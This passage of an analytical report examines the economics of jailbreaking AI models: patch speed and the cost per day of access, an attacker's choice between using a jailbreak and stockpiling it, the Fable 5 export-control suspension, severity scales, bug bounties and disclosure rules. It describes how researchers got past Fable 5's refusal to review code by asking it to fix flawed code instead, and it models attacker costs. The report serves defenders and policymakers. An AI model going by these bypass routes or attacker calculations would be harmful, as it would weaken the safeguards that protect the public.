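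They then patched four small models by adjusting the models' internal activations to push them towards refusing. The averages across the four models are:

| Patching method | Harmful wordings refused | Harmless neighbours answered |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 30% | 98% |
| AlphaSteer | 80% | 90% |
| AdaSteer | 85% | 83% |
| AST | 90% | 52% |
| CAST | 73% | 80% |

AST refused more of the harmful wordings than any other method, but it also refused almost half of the harmless neighbours. It pushes the model towards refusal on every request, while the other methods adjust the push to the request. Even AST missed a tenth of the harmful wordings, so if an attacker tried all 20 versions of a request, the patched model would fail to refuse two of them on average.

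Ordinary tests can miss this kind of damage. CAST lowered one model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by only 0.07 percentage points, but the share of harmless neighbours that the model answered fell by 26 points. Peng and colleagues checked for false positives on ordinary chats, few of which would have resembled a jailbreak, so their patch may have blocked more unusual but legitimate requests than the check showed.

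The exact percentages don't apply to Claude or GPT, whose developers rely heavily on separate classifiers. But the same test would work on a patched classifier and would be much more informative than resending the original jailbreak.

### The price of a day's access

Suppose a jailbreak costs *C* to find and works for *T* days before the developer patches it. An attacker who wants continuous access then pays an average of

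*C* / *T* per day

The table applies this to two figures from earlier sections. One is the $330 that UK AISI spent on queries to break Anthropic's classifiers. The other is $14,200, FAR.AI's estimated minimum cost of jailbreaking the models it could not break.

| Cost of finding a jailbreak | Works for 30 days | Works for 7 days | Works for 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $330 | $11 a day | $47 a day | $330 a day |
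| $14,200 | $473 a day | $2,029 a day | $14,200 a day |

The table shows how the two kinds of defence combine, though neither figure is a full price. Patching in a week instead of a month makes access 4.3 times as expensive per day, whatever the jailbreak cost, so access through a cheap jailbreak is still cheap. The developer would have to patch every $330 jailbreak within 17 hours to make it cost as much per day as a $14,200 one that lasts a month.

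Monitoring and patching also multiply each other's effect on an attacker's costs. Adding the $16,500 for accounts from the earlier example would bring the cost of UK AISI's search to $16,830. Access would then cost $561 a day if the developer patched in 30 days and $2,404 a day if it patched in seven.

The average cost per day matters only to attackers who need access for a long time. A fraudster who wants 90 days of access needs three jailbreaks if each lasts 30 days, and 13 if each lasts seven. At $330 each, the total rises from $990 to $4,290. Someone who can finish in two days needs one jailbreak either way, so faster patching doesn't raise their cost until *T* falls below two days.

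*T* also includes the time before the developer knows about the jailbreak. If a jailbreak takes 25 days to notice and five to fix, halving the time to fix it shortens *T* only from 30 days to 27.5, while halving the time to notice it shortens *T* to 17.5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate and fix jailbreaks, even though this causes real problems with customers.

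New jailbreaks are hard to notice because a classifier that recognised them would have blocked them. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) tested a program that combines suspected jailbreaks with known harmful questions and checks whether a model answers them. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the program caught only 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, fewer than a classifier that the researchers kept retraining caught. The program was better at finding kinds of attack that the classifier had not been trained on, so the paper suggests using it to alert human analysts.

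### Whether to use a jailbreak or save it

An attacker can keep a spare jailbreak to avoid losing access when a patch arrives. Attackers may also have a reason to save one for next year's models, which will be more useful to criminals than this year's. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a 2026 blog post, gives a simple model of the choice between using a jailbreak now and saving it.

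Let *h* be the jailbreak's half-life in months, the time after which it has an even chance of having stopped working. Let *τ* be the number of months in which AI capability doubles. The model assumes that each doubling adds one unit of value, so a jailbreak worth 1 today is worth 2 after one doubling and 3 after two, provided it still works. The expected value of waiting Δ months is then

*U*(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/*h*) × (1 + Δ/*τ*)

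where 2^(−Δ/*h*) is the chance that the jailbreak survives and (1 + Δ/*τ*) is what it is worth if it does. The chance of survival falls at a steady rate of (ln 2)/*h* a month, where ln 2 is about 0.69. The value grows at a rate of 1/(*τ* + Δ), which slows down as the attacker waits. Waiting stops paying when the two rates are equal:

1/(*τ* + Δ) = (ln 2)/*h*, so the best delay is Δ = *h*/ln 2 − *τ*

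If this is negative, the attacker should use the jailbreak at once. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* sets *τ* to 4.3 months, a figure from METR, an evaluation group that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete. With that value, the attacker gains by waiting only if the half-life is longer than about three months (4.3 × 0.69).

| Half-life | Best delay | Chance it still works then | Expected value (using it now = 1) |
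|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | None | 100% | 1 |
| 3 months | 1 day | 99% | 1.00 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.22 |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.90 |
| 24 months | 30 months | 42% | 3.35 |

If attackers stockpile jailbreaks, the ones developers see are not the best that exist, and safeguards look stronger than they are. The post's author thinks it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are doing this but offers no direct evidence.

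The result depends heavily on how value grows with capability. If the value doubled with each doubling in capability, instead of rising by one unit, the attacker should use the jailbreak at once when *h* is below 4.3 months and otherwise wait for as long as the growth lasts. If the value levels off because the current model already does everything a fraudster needs, the attacker has little reason to wait. METR's figure measures the length of tasks, and nobody knows how closely a criminal's profits follow it.

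The model also assumes a patient attacker. If the jailbreak's half-life is six months, and the attacker's chance of still being free and in business also halves every six months, the combined half-life is three months and the gain from waiting disappears. Even without that risk, some attackers would not wait 4.4 months for an expected gain of 22% and a 40% chance of losing everything.

A steady half-life is probably unrealistic too, because many jailbreaks stop working all at once when a new model comes out. 0DIN's count of known jailbreaks that still worked fell by 30% from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, and by 88% from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5. With a 12% chance of surviving the second change, a jailbreak would have been worth saving only if Fable 5 was more than eight times as useful to the attacker as Opus 4.8. These figures probably overstate the risk of waiting, because 0DIN's count for Fable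 5 is a minimum and its jailbreaks were known to at least one security company, so a secret one might last longer.

The half-life of a saved jailbreak differs from *T*, the time a jailbreak lasts once it is in use. A developer can shorten *T* by reacting faster to the attacks it sees, but it can't see a jailbreak that nobody is using. A saved jailbreak stops working only if someone else finds it or a general improvement happens to block it. To discourage stockpiling, developers therefore need broad patches and active searches of their own.

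### What happened with software flaws

People have stockpiled software flaws for decades. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation estimated that a flaw known only to its finder lasts a median of about five years before others discover and disclose it. If jailbreaks lasted that long, an attacker following the timing model would wait almost seven years. By then, the developer would probably have retired every model the jailbreak was meant for. Jailbreaks presumably don't last as long, but there is no comparable measurement.

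Developers of hosted models also have an advantage over software companies because they can patch a model for every user at once, while software fixes take time to reach users. *Aftershock* (2026) measured how long Android systems stayed exposed after programmers fixed a flaw in Linux, on which Android is built. For the shared version of the Android core that Google updates monthly, the median delay was 21.5 days, and 39% of cases were still unpatched after 30 days. For Google's own Pixel phones, the median was 181 days, though this is based on only eight cases. In the meantime, anyone can study the published fix and work out how to attack devices that don't have it yet. Retraining a private classifier reveals much less to attackers.

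Patching can also make the next jailbreak harder to find, depending on how many weaknesses are left. If a model has 50 weaknesses, all equally easy to find, and the developer patches ten, the next search takes 25% longer on average because a fifth of the targets are gone. If the model has 10,000, patching ten lengthens the search by only 0.1%. Patching shortens *T* in both cases but noticeably raises *C* only in the first.

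Security researchers have argued about the same question for software. In 2004, Eric Rescorla studied records of reported flaws and could not rule out that people keep finding flaws in a given program at a constant rate for years. If so, fixing one flaw barely reduces the number left, while announcing it helps attackers target everyone who hasn't installed the fix. In 2006, Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter examined seven and a half years of flaws in the OpenBSD operating system and found that people were reporting flaws in its original code less and less often, which suggests that fewer were left. But the decline was slow, and the median flaw in that code survived for at least 2.6 years.

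Language models don't fit either case neatly. Much of OpenBSD's original code stayed the same throughout the study, whereas AI developers replace their models every few months, and each new model may have its own weaknesses. But a developer can reuse its classifiers and training examples for the next model. 0DIN's falling counts don't settle the question because they leave out new jailbreaks.

Simple attacks may rely on a limited number of weaknesses. FAR.AI's expert and its random search mostly exploited the same weak points in Grok and Gemini, which suggests that there are far fewer weaknesses than prompts that exploit them. It's harder to see how developers could patch every weakness that a search like UK AISI's could find, because it writes a new attack for each classifier it targets.

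### The Fable 5 suspension

The best-documented patch of a leading model followed the suspension of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a few trusted partners. Within days, according to CNAS, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken Fable 5.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that it was an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence, in this case before giving any foreign person access to either model. Fortune (2026) reported that the order applied even to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone that evening.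 The government did not make the letter public (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, 2026), so outsiders had to rely on each side's description of the problem.

Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. That evening, Anthropic called it a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said the government had given it only verbal evidence, though it had reviewed a report it believed was behind the order. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases. CNAS reported that the administration said a "highly credible trusted partner" had found the jailbreak. CNAS also wrote that the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and take the model offline. If so, the government expected a patch within about three days of launch.

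*The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* (Willison, 2026) quotes an account of the researchers' work by Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty programme. The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. The model refused to review the code for security problems but fixed it when asked, and the researchers then turned the results into test scripts through several manual steps. Moussouris regarded this as ordinary defensive work and argued that no developer could block it without making the model worse at fixing bugs.

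Anthropic's later tests support the view that the jailbreak gave attackers little. The company reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. In the one case where Fable 5 had produced code to exploit a flaw, every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so the government and Amazon could check it. The tests don't show whether someone could have extended the technique to more dangerous work, which may have been what worried officials. The immediate cause of the order is also disputed, because 0DIN attributed it to a different jailbreak that a well-known researcher had published a few days earlier.

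In response, Anthropic worked closely with the government to train a new classifier. On June 26, the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The patch took at most 18 days from the order, but Anthropic may have known about the technique earlier. Its timeline doesn't include the date the classifier was finished. Shutting the model down had stopped the jailbreak within hours, but it also blocked every harmless request.

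The new classifier's block rate of over 99% may not stop a persistent attacker. If 1% of attempts got through at random, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after 69 attempts. Anthropic says the answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help. The 99% figure covers only the technique in Amazon's report, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier handles variants.

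The classifier now flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which partly supports Moussouris's warning, though Anthropic did not say how many more. A developer can later refine a hurried patch so that it flags fewer harmless requests. For Fable 5's biology safeguards, Anthropic rewrote the rules with advice from experts, retrained the classifier on new examples and checked that it still caught harmful requests. The new version blocks far fewer harmless requests.

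### Deciding which jailbreaks are urgent

Developers often have to choose between a quick, crude patch and a slower, more precise one. Suppose a stopgap is ready after one day but blocks 0.5% of harmless requests, while a better classifier takes two weeks. On a service with ten million harmless requests a day, using the stopgap for 13 days blocks 650,000 of them. That may be justified to stop a jailbreak that helps people make nerve agents, but not to stop one that only gives them information they could get from any other model.

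After the suspension, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to make such judgements about hacking. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), each meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four questions, and the total determines its level. They can raise the level if it seems to understate the danger, for example because no fix will be available soon, but they can't lower it. CNAS had proposed its own four questions on June 26, and they overlap with Anthropic's.

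| Question | Anthropic's term | CNAS's term |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is the help, compared with what people can already get? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many different requests does it work on? | Breadth | Universality |
| Does it work in long conversations and multi-step tasks? | None | Depth |
| How much work does it take to turn it into an attack? | Ease of weaponization | None |
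| How easily can others get hold of it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |

On Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak with no capability gain is CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. Based on Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would probably have been rated at or near CJS-0. This approach makes sense for a single incident, but capability gain depends on what other models already offer, so each new weakly defended model lowers the severity rating of jailbreaks on well-defended ones. If every developer reasoned this way, each could treat its own jailbreaks as less urgent because of the others' weak safeguards.

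The bigger difference between the two proposals is who decides. Anthropic's would have developers score jailbreaks in a way that governments and other companies can follow. CNAS wants the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency to run a permanent process for reproducing each reported jailbreak, trying variants, testing it on other companies' models and choosing a response in proportion to the risk. Responses could range from a patch, through identity checks, to cutting off public access. Officials could also warn and help the likely targets, which would be useful if a patch will take weeks.

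A standing process might have prevented the confusion on June 12, when the government's letter gave no details of its concern and Anthropic had to infer which report had prompted it. But a government process could be slower than a company's own engineers, and it would need people who can judge a jailbreak within hours.

Neither proposal sets deadlines in days. Anthropic promises to begin preliminary measures immediately once it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, such as one that criminals are using to cripple power grids or banks. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It has not committed to a time for less severe classes. The promise to begin immediately also doesn't specify when the fix will be finished, which is what determines *T*.

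### Publishing the time to fix

The cost of access depends on *T*, and outsiders don't know *T* for any leading developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies set their own timetables for fixing reported jailbreaks and don't promise to act. Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, in October 2025 and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that an independent organisation publish the frequency and severity of each model's jailbreaks and how long they take to fix.

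For each serious jailbreak, the useful dates would be when someone first used it (as far as the logs show), when the developer learned of it, when a stopgap went in and when the final patch did. Developers could release these dates a few months late and without describing the jailbreak. An average fix time would hide the worst cases, so they should also publish the slowest tenth of fix times. A developer that fixes nine jailbreaks in a day each and leaves the tenth open for a year has an average of about 37 days, even though attackers have a working jailbreak all year.

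Judging developers only by dates would reward them for blocking one sentence and declaring the problem fixed. Independent testers should therefore write new variants of the jailbreak after each patch, along with similar but harmless prompts like those in *PatchBench*. If none of 60 randomly chosen variants gets through, the true success rate is probably below 5%. The testers should also get a fixed budget to adapt the old jailbreak to the patched model. If UK AISI's $330 search still costs $330 after the patch, the developer has shortened *T* without raising *C*, and the attacker can have a working jailbreak again the same week.

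## What bug bounties reveal about the price of a jailbreak

Software companies have long run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, but AI developers were slower to pay for jailbreaks. In August 2024, no technology company had a formal process for paying researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). OpenAI now offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak in biology, about 150 times what UK AISI spent on queries in its automated search. The two figures are too far apart for both to be accurate prices for roughly the same thing.

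### Measuring security with a reward

The theory comes from Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, who defined a system's cost to break as the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a vulnerability in it. Cryptographers could already estimate this for a cipher by pricing the best tools and techniques available. Nobody could do the same for ordinary software, so Schechter proposed finding out with rewards, in two ways:

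- A reward for the first report of a working exploit gives an upper limit. If a tester sells one for $10,000, a criminal could presumably have bought it at that price, so breaking the system costs at most $10,000.
- A reward for every distinct vulnerability gives a lower limit, provided that the developer fixes each one and keeps paying until the reports stop. If nobody comes forward at $10,000, nobody expects to find another vulnerability for less.

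A high fixed reward wastes money when flaws are easy to find. Schechter therefore suggested starting with a low reward and raising it over time. A tester who finds a flaw may wait for a higher reward, but risks losing it if someone else reports the flaw first. Ozment (2004), in *Bug Auctions*, treated this scheme as an auction and pointed out that testers share search methods, so several of them will find the same flaw.

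A bounty's price is a good estimate of the cost to break a model only if competition among testers is strong. Suppose the best tester can find a flaw for $5,000 of effort and the next best needs $20,000. The best tester can safely wait until the offer approaches $20,000, and an observer who relies on that price would overestimate the cost about fourfold. The gap between the best two testers should be small among a thousand of similar skill, but it could be large among a dozen invited ones.

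In a 2005 talk, *Vulnerability markets*, Böhme called the real market for flaws "neither structured nor liquid". Few trades take place in an illiquid market, so the price of one is a poor guide to the price of the next. One proposed alternative is the exploit derivative, a contract that pays out if a particular security event happens. If a contract pays $100 when someone reports a universal jailbreak of a given model before the end of the year, and it trades at $30, traders think the chance is about 30%. That price would be more informative than an unclaimed bounty, but only if enough people traded the contract.

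### When an unclaimed reward is evidence of strength

Schechter's lower limit assumes that capable people know about the reward, can enter, expect the developer to pay and actually try. Suppose each serious entrant has a 20% chance of breaking a weak model and a 1% chance of breaking a strong one.

| Serious entrants | Chance the weak model survives | Chance the strong model survives | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
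| 0 | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 3 | 51% | 97% | 1.9 |
| 10 | 11% | 90% | 8.4 |
| 30 | 0.1% | 74% | about 600 |

After 30 serious attempts, an unclaimed reward is strong evidence that the model is hard to break. After three, it is barely better than a guess, and if nobody tried, it is no evidence at all, even though the reward is the same in all three cases.

Schechter's example of a convincing reward was the one of up to $200,000 that RSA, a cryptography company, offered for breaking its cipher's keys. Anyone could work on the problem and check a solution with a little arithmetic. Jailbreak bounties mostly lack both features, because the developer chooses who takes part and judges whether they have succeeded.

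### What the developers offer

Anthropic's first jailbreak bounty offered up to $15,000 (*Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, 2024). In May 2025, the company offered up to $25,000 for breaking classifiers it had not yet released (Anthropic, 2025). OpenAI set the same top prize in its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) and *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026). On July 9, 2026, it doubled the top prize to $50,000 and made the programme permanent (OpenAI, 2026). In the table, "weapons" means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and "NDA" means a non-disclosure agreement.

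| Programme | Dates | Task | Top reward | Entry | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, prototype classifiers | From August 2024 | One jailbreak for ten questions on weapons | $15,000 | By invitation | 183 active testers, no universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic, public demonstration | February 3–10, 2025 | Eight questions on chemical weapons | $20,000 | Open | 339 participants, $55,000 paid to four teams |
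| Anthropic, unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | May 2025 | Universal jailbreak for weapons | $25,000 | By invitation | Not in the announcement |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 and later systems | From May 22, 2025 | Universal jailbreak, now for biology | $35,000 by mid-2026 | By invitation, NDA | Not in the announcement |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | From July 2025 | One prompt for ten questions on biology and chemistry | $25,000 | Vetted, NDA | Not in the announcement |
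| OpenAI, GPT-5 | From September 2025 | The same | $25,000 | Vetted, NDA | Not in the announcement |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | April 23 to July 27, 2026 | One prompt for five questions on biology | $25,000, then $50,000 | Vetted, NDA | Not in the announcement |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | From July 9, 2026 | Universal jailbreak for biology | $50,000 | Vetted, NDA | Not in the announcement |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 | From about July 1, 2026 | Jailbreaks for hacking | None | Open, no NDA | Not in the announcement |

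The $35,000 figure comes from *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a critique written while OpenAI was still offering $25,000 for GPT-5.5. The Fable 5 programme runs on HackerOne, which manages bounties. Quartz (2026) reported the plan for the programme just after the government lifted its export controls, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the programme as unpaid.

The February 2025 demonstration is the most informative of these. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, Anthropic promised $20,000 to the first participant to pass all eight levels with a single universal jailbreak and $10,000 to the first to do so with several. It paid $55,000, almost twice the total it had promised, because four teams passed. Participants spent about 3,700 hours in total, so the payouts come to about $15 an hour, or $162 per participant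 if divided equally.

By Schechter's reasoning, the $20,000 prize sets an upper limit on what a universal jailbreak of that system cost in February 2025. This assumes the winner would have sold the jailbreak to a criminal for the same amount, but many researchers would refuse to do that at any price. A criminal might therefore have had to pay more or find a less scrupulous tester.

OpenAI's increase from $25,000 to $50,000 resembles Schechter's rising offer, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.5 was too hard to break for $25,000. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement whether anyone had claimed the old reward, and it may have raised the amount to attract more applicants or because Anthropic was paying more. It had also changed the task, from ten questions in 2025 to five. The higher reward applied to GPT-5.5 for the last 18 days of testing, a rare case of a developer doubling the price while the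 model stayed the same. Comparing the number of claims before and after July 9 would be a small test of the theory.

### One prize and ten entrants

OpenAI's earlier rules promised the $25,000 only to the first person with a universal jailbreak. The July announcement doesn't repeat that condition, but suppose it still applies. If *R* is the prize, *s* the chance that anyone succeeds and *n* the number of equally able entrants, each can expect

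*R* × *s* / *n*

before costs. With a $50,000 prize, ten entrants and a certain winner, that is $5,000. If there is only an even chance that anyone succeeds, it is $2,500.

Three kinds of entrant would weigh this prize against different costs. The first searches by hand for 27 hours at $100 an hour, as in the earlier estimate for Anthropic's older classifiers. The second already has an automated search tool and spends $330 on queries. The third spends the same on queries but must first build the tool, at the $48,000 assumed earlier for three months of skilled work.

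| Entrant | Cost of entering | Expected prize | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches by hand | $2,700 | $5,000 | $2,300 |
| Already has a search tool | $330 | $5,000 | $4,670 |
| Builds a search tool first | $48,330 | $5,000 | −$43,330 |

The tool would presumably give its owner better odds than one in ten. But even someone certain to win would gain only $1,670 after paying for three months of development, so a single bounty gives almost nobody a financial reason to invent a new method of attack. At $4,670 per contest, the builder would have to enter 11 to recover the $48,000. Schechter noted a similar exception in 2002. A system that costs $1,000 to break protects $100 only if a thief can't spread that cost over ten or more thefts. A criminal with many uses for jailbreaks may have a reason to build the tool when a bounty hunter has none, so an unclaimed bounty is weak evidence about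 attacks like UK AISI's.

Paying only the first finder also weakens the lower limit that an unclaimed bounty puts on the price of a jailbreak. If ten entrants each expect $5,000 from a $50,000 prize, anyone who thinks the search will cost $6,000 won't enter, even though that is far less than the prize. An unclaimed prize then suggests only that nobody expected to find a jailbreak for less than about $5,000. The stronger people believe the model to be, the fewer of them will try. If there is an even chance that anyone succeeds, the person searching by hand expects to win $2,500 for work that costs $2,700, and so doesn't enter.

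On the same assumptions, a prize can't attract effort worth much more than the prize itself. When a winner is certain and each search by hand costs $2,700, joining is worthwhile until there are 18 entrants, who together spend 486 hours. If effort did follow money this way, an observer could estimate the hours spent from the size of the prize.

The 2025 demonstration suggests that a bounty's reward doesn't reflect the value of the work people do to win it. At $100 an hour, participants put in $370,000 worth of work for $30,000 in advertised prizes. Some may have overestimated their chances or valued their time at much less than $100 an hour. Many probably took part because they enjoyed the puzzle, wanted the reputation or hoped to make the system safer. Such volunteers save the developer money, but they also mean that the reward can't be used to estimate what the same work would cost if it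 were paid by the hour.

### Why a criminal would pay a different price

Entry rules may keep out the person who would find a jailbreak for the least money. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the best performer on Gray Swan's original public platform was a lawyer from Melbourne who was good at tricking models. OpenAI asks applicants for their affiliation and experience, and might have rejected someone like that. Schechter thought the only reliable way to measure a system's security was to invite anyone with the talent to attack it.

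Schechter also wanted anonymous reporting, so that a middleman could buy a flaw cheaply and resell it to the developer. Such trading would bring prices closer together, but it is hard to do when each participant must apply by name. 0DIN, which runs its own bounty programme, is a middleman for jailbreaks, and in June 2026 it had 11 that worked on Fable 5. But Anthropic's programme for that model pays nothing, so 0DIN had no official reward to collect for them.

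Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack leading models, because testing AI agents takes more technical knowledge than fooling a chatbot did. The company's community of about 15,000 has not shrunk, but Fredrikson said that keeping it engaged had taken a lot of work. Its October 2026 contest offered $300,000 in prizes, but these were for prompt injection, so they don't show the price of a jailbreak. If skilled testers are getting scarcer, rewards could rise even if models become no harder to break.

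The tasks are narrow. The GPT-5.5 programme covered that model only in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and required one prompt that got the model to answer all five questions. A jailbreak with an independent 60% chance of working on each question would get all five answers 8% of the time and at least three 68% of the time. Three answers might be enough for an attacker, but they would earn an entrant at most a smaller award, at OpenAI's discretion. Willison (2025) criticised Anthropic's first programme on similar grounds, arguing that a jailbreak for only some of the questions would still have revealed worrying gaps.

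A biology bounty also offers no prize for jailbreaks that enable other kinds of harm. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a recent universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. OpenAI's biology programme would not cover that jailbreak.

These restrictions tend to make the official reward an overestimate of what an attacker needs to spend. Account bans have the opposite effect, because a bounty programme has to exempt its testers from them, while a criminal might need to spend the $16,500 on accounts estimated earlier. OpenAI's rules for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 partly allow for this by requiring a prompt that doesn't trigger moderation. That tests whether the finished jailbreak is stealthy, but the search for it may have been easy to detect.

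OpenAI does pay for some information about that missing cost. The public safety bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched in March covers ways to evade bans, get round controls on automation and manipulate the signals it uses to decide whether to trust an account. It excludes jailbreaks. Quinn gives its maximum reward as $7,500. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* counted only six rewards, and the average over the previous three months was $250, which is the minimum and a thirtieth of the maximum. According to the critique, OpenAI's systems were probably already fairly robust, but outsiders can't tell because OpenAI doesn't explain which reports it accepts.

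### What software flaws have sold for

Software flaws have a longer but patchy price history. Financial Cryptography's *The Market Price of a Vulnerability* (2006) relayed a security researcher's account of Russian hackers who sold an exploit for a serious Windows flaw to anyone with $4,000. Redmond Magazine's *Researchers Seek Cash for Software Flaws* (2007) reported that the researcher Charlie Miller had sold one flaw to the US government for $50,000, and that iDefense, a company that bought flaws, had paid another researcher hundreds of dollars for each.

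| When reported | What was for sale | Buyer | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2006 | Exploit for a Windows flaw | Criminals | $4,000 per copy |
| July 2007 | One flaw | US government | $50,000 |
| July 2007 | About a dozen flaws | iDefense | Hundreds of dollars each |
| 2023 | Worst security flaws in OpenAI's products | OpenAI | Up to $20,000 |
| Spring 2026 | The same | OpenAI | Up to $100,000 |
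| November 2026 | The same, with bonuses | OpenAI | Up to $172,000 |
| July 2026 | Universal biology jailbreak | OpenAI | $50,000 |

The seller's total revenue matters more than the price of one copy. Thirteen criminals paying $4,000 each would bring in $52,000, slightly more than OpenAI's reward for a jailbreak. But the developer is more likely to notice a jailbreak that many buyers use, and a patch would make every copy worthless at once.

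Miller's experience shows what Böhme meant by an illiquid market. Miller struggled to find buyers, and in one case the software's maker fixed the flaw before the sale was complete. Information is also hard to sell because a buyer who sees enough to judge it may no longer need to pay. Jailbreak sellers face the same difficulties. In Infosecurity Magazine's *The Murky Market for Zero-Day Bugs*, Stephen Sims, who regularly sells exploits, says that intermediaries for governments pay much more than bounties, but forbid the seller to talk about the flaw and may take six months to pay.

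OpenAI's security rewards have risen far faster than its jailbreak rewards. The original maximum was $20,000, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reported that an ordinary critical flaw now earns up to $30,000 and an exceptional one up to $100,000 before bonuses. Six weeks before the increase, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, used Claude to help break into OpenAI, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026).

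A reward reflects what the flaw would cost the buyer as well as what it costs to find, so higher rewards for security flaws don't show that they are harder to find than jailbreaks. A break-in can expose the company's own secrets and its customers' data, while the victims of a jailbroken model are mostly strangers. Under Anderson's argument about incentives, we would expect a company to pay more to avoid its own losses.

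Higher rewards may not be the best use of the money either. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* summarises a study, with researchers from MIT and Harvard, of the trade in software flaws unknown to the maker. The study found that price alone doesn't control the market, and that paying for better discovery tools depleted attackers' stockpiles more efficiently. If jailbreaks work the same way, spending $50,000 on better automated search might achieve more than another $50,000 prize, particularly as the prize gives people little reason to build such a tool.

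### Secrecy and safe harbour

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers' rules leave researchers without a safe way to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have. Anthropic and OpenAI pay for some, but they grade reports against criteria that participants can't see, and their NDAs have no end date. Anthropic's NDA even covers jailbreaks that the company has already fixed. A researcher who won't sign can either keep quiet or publish the jailbreak on social media, where criminals can read it too.

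The NDAs may also prevent a finder from warning other developers. That is a serious drawback if attackers choose the weakest available model, because jailbreaks that work on several companies' models most need sharing. By contrast, for ordinary software flaws, Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks researchers to report a flaw to every AI company it affects, and Anthropic promises in its security bounty rules never to restrict such reports.

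That bounty also offers safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who research flaws in good faith. Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from the programme and asks people to report them by email instead. Its research guidelines also rule out tools that generate a lot of traffic, so an outsider running a search of 660,000 queries could hardly rely on the promise even if jailbreaks were included. This probably helps explain why the best public evidence on automated search comes from a government institute that had the developers' cooperation.

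Developers have reasons for these restrictions. Anthropic said it limited its May 2025 programme to invited researchers so that it could give them timely feedback. In 2023, OpenAI kept model safety out of its bounty because such problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Google similarly says that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this reasoning, and Peng and colleagues' results with rapid patching support their view.

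The case for vetting and secrecy is stronger in biology. A successful entrant has obtained detailed answers about biological weapons, so the developer has good reason to want to know who they are. Publishing the jailbreak can also do harm even after it is fixed, because a reworded version may still work, or the original may work on another company's model. A software flaw, by contrast, is much safer to discuss once users have installed the patch. The critics accept part of this argument and would let NDAs permanently cover full prompts and harmful answers, but they would allow researchers to describe their work in general terms after a fix and to warn governments and other affected developers.

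The Fable 5 hacking programme shows that a developer can offer looser terms. Anyone can submit a jailbreak, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other companies. But the programme doesn't pay for jailbreaks, so it provides no evidence of their price, and its open terms don't cover biology.

In *From bugs to bypasses* (September 2025), the UK's AISI and National Cyber Security Centre explored how far disclosure practices from cyber security could be adapted to AI safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a body for jailbreaks modelled fairly closely on CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has taken reports of software flaws, brokered fixes among the affected companies and arranged when to publish since 1988. The new body would accept reports all year, grade them by one public standard, notify every affected developer at once and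 pay finders from a fund to which the developers contribute. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC, but it still depends on developers choosing to respond.

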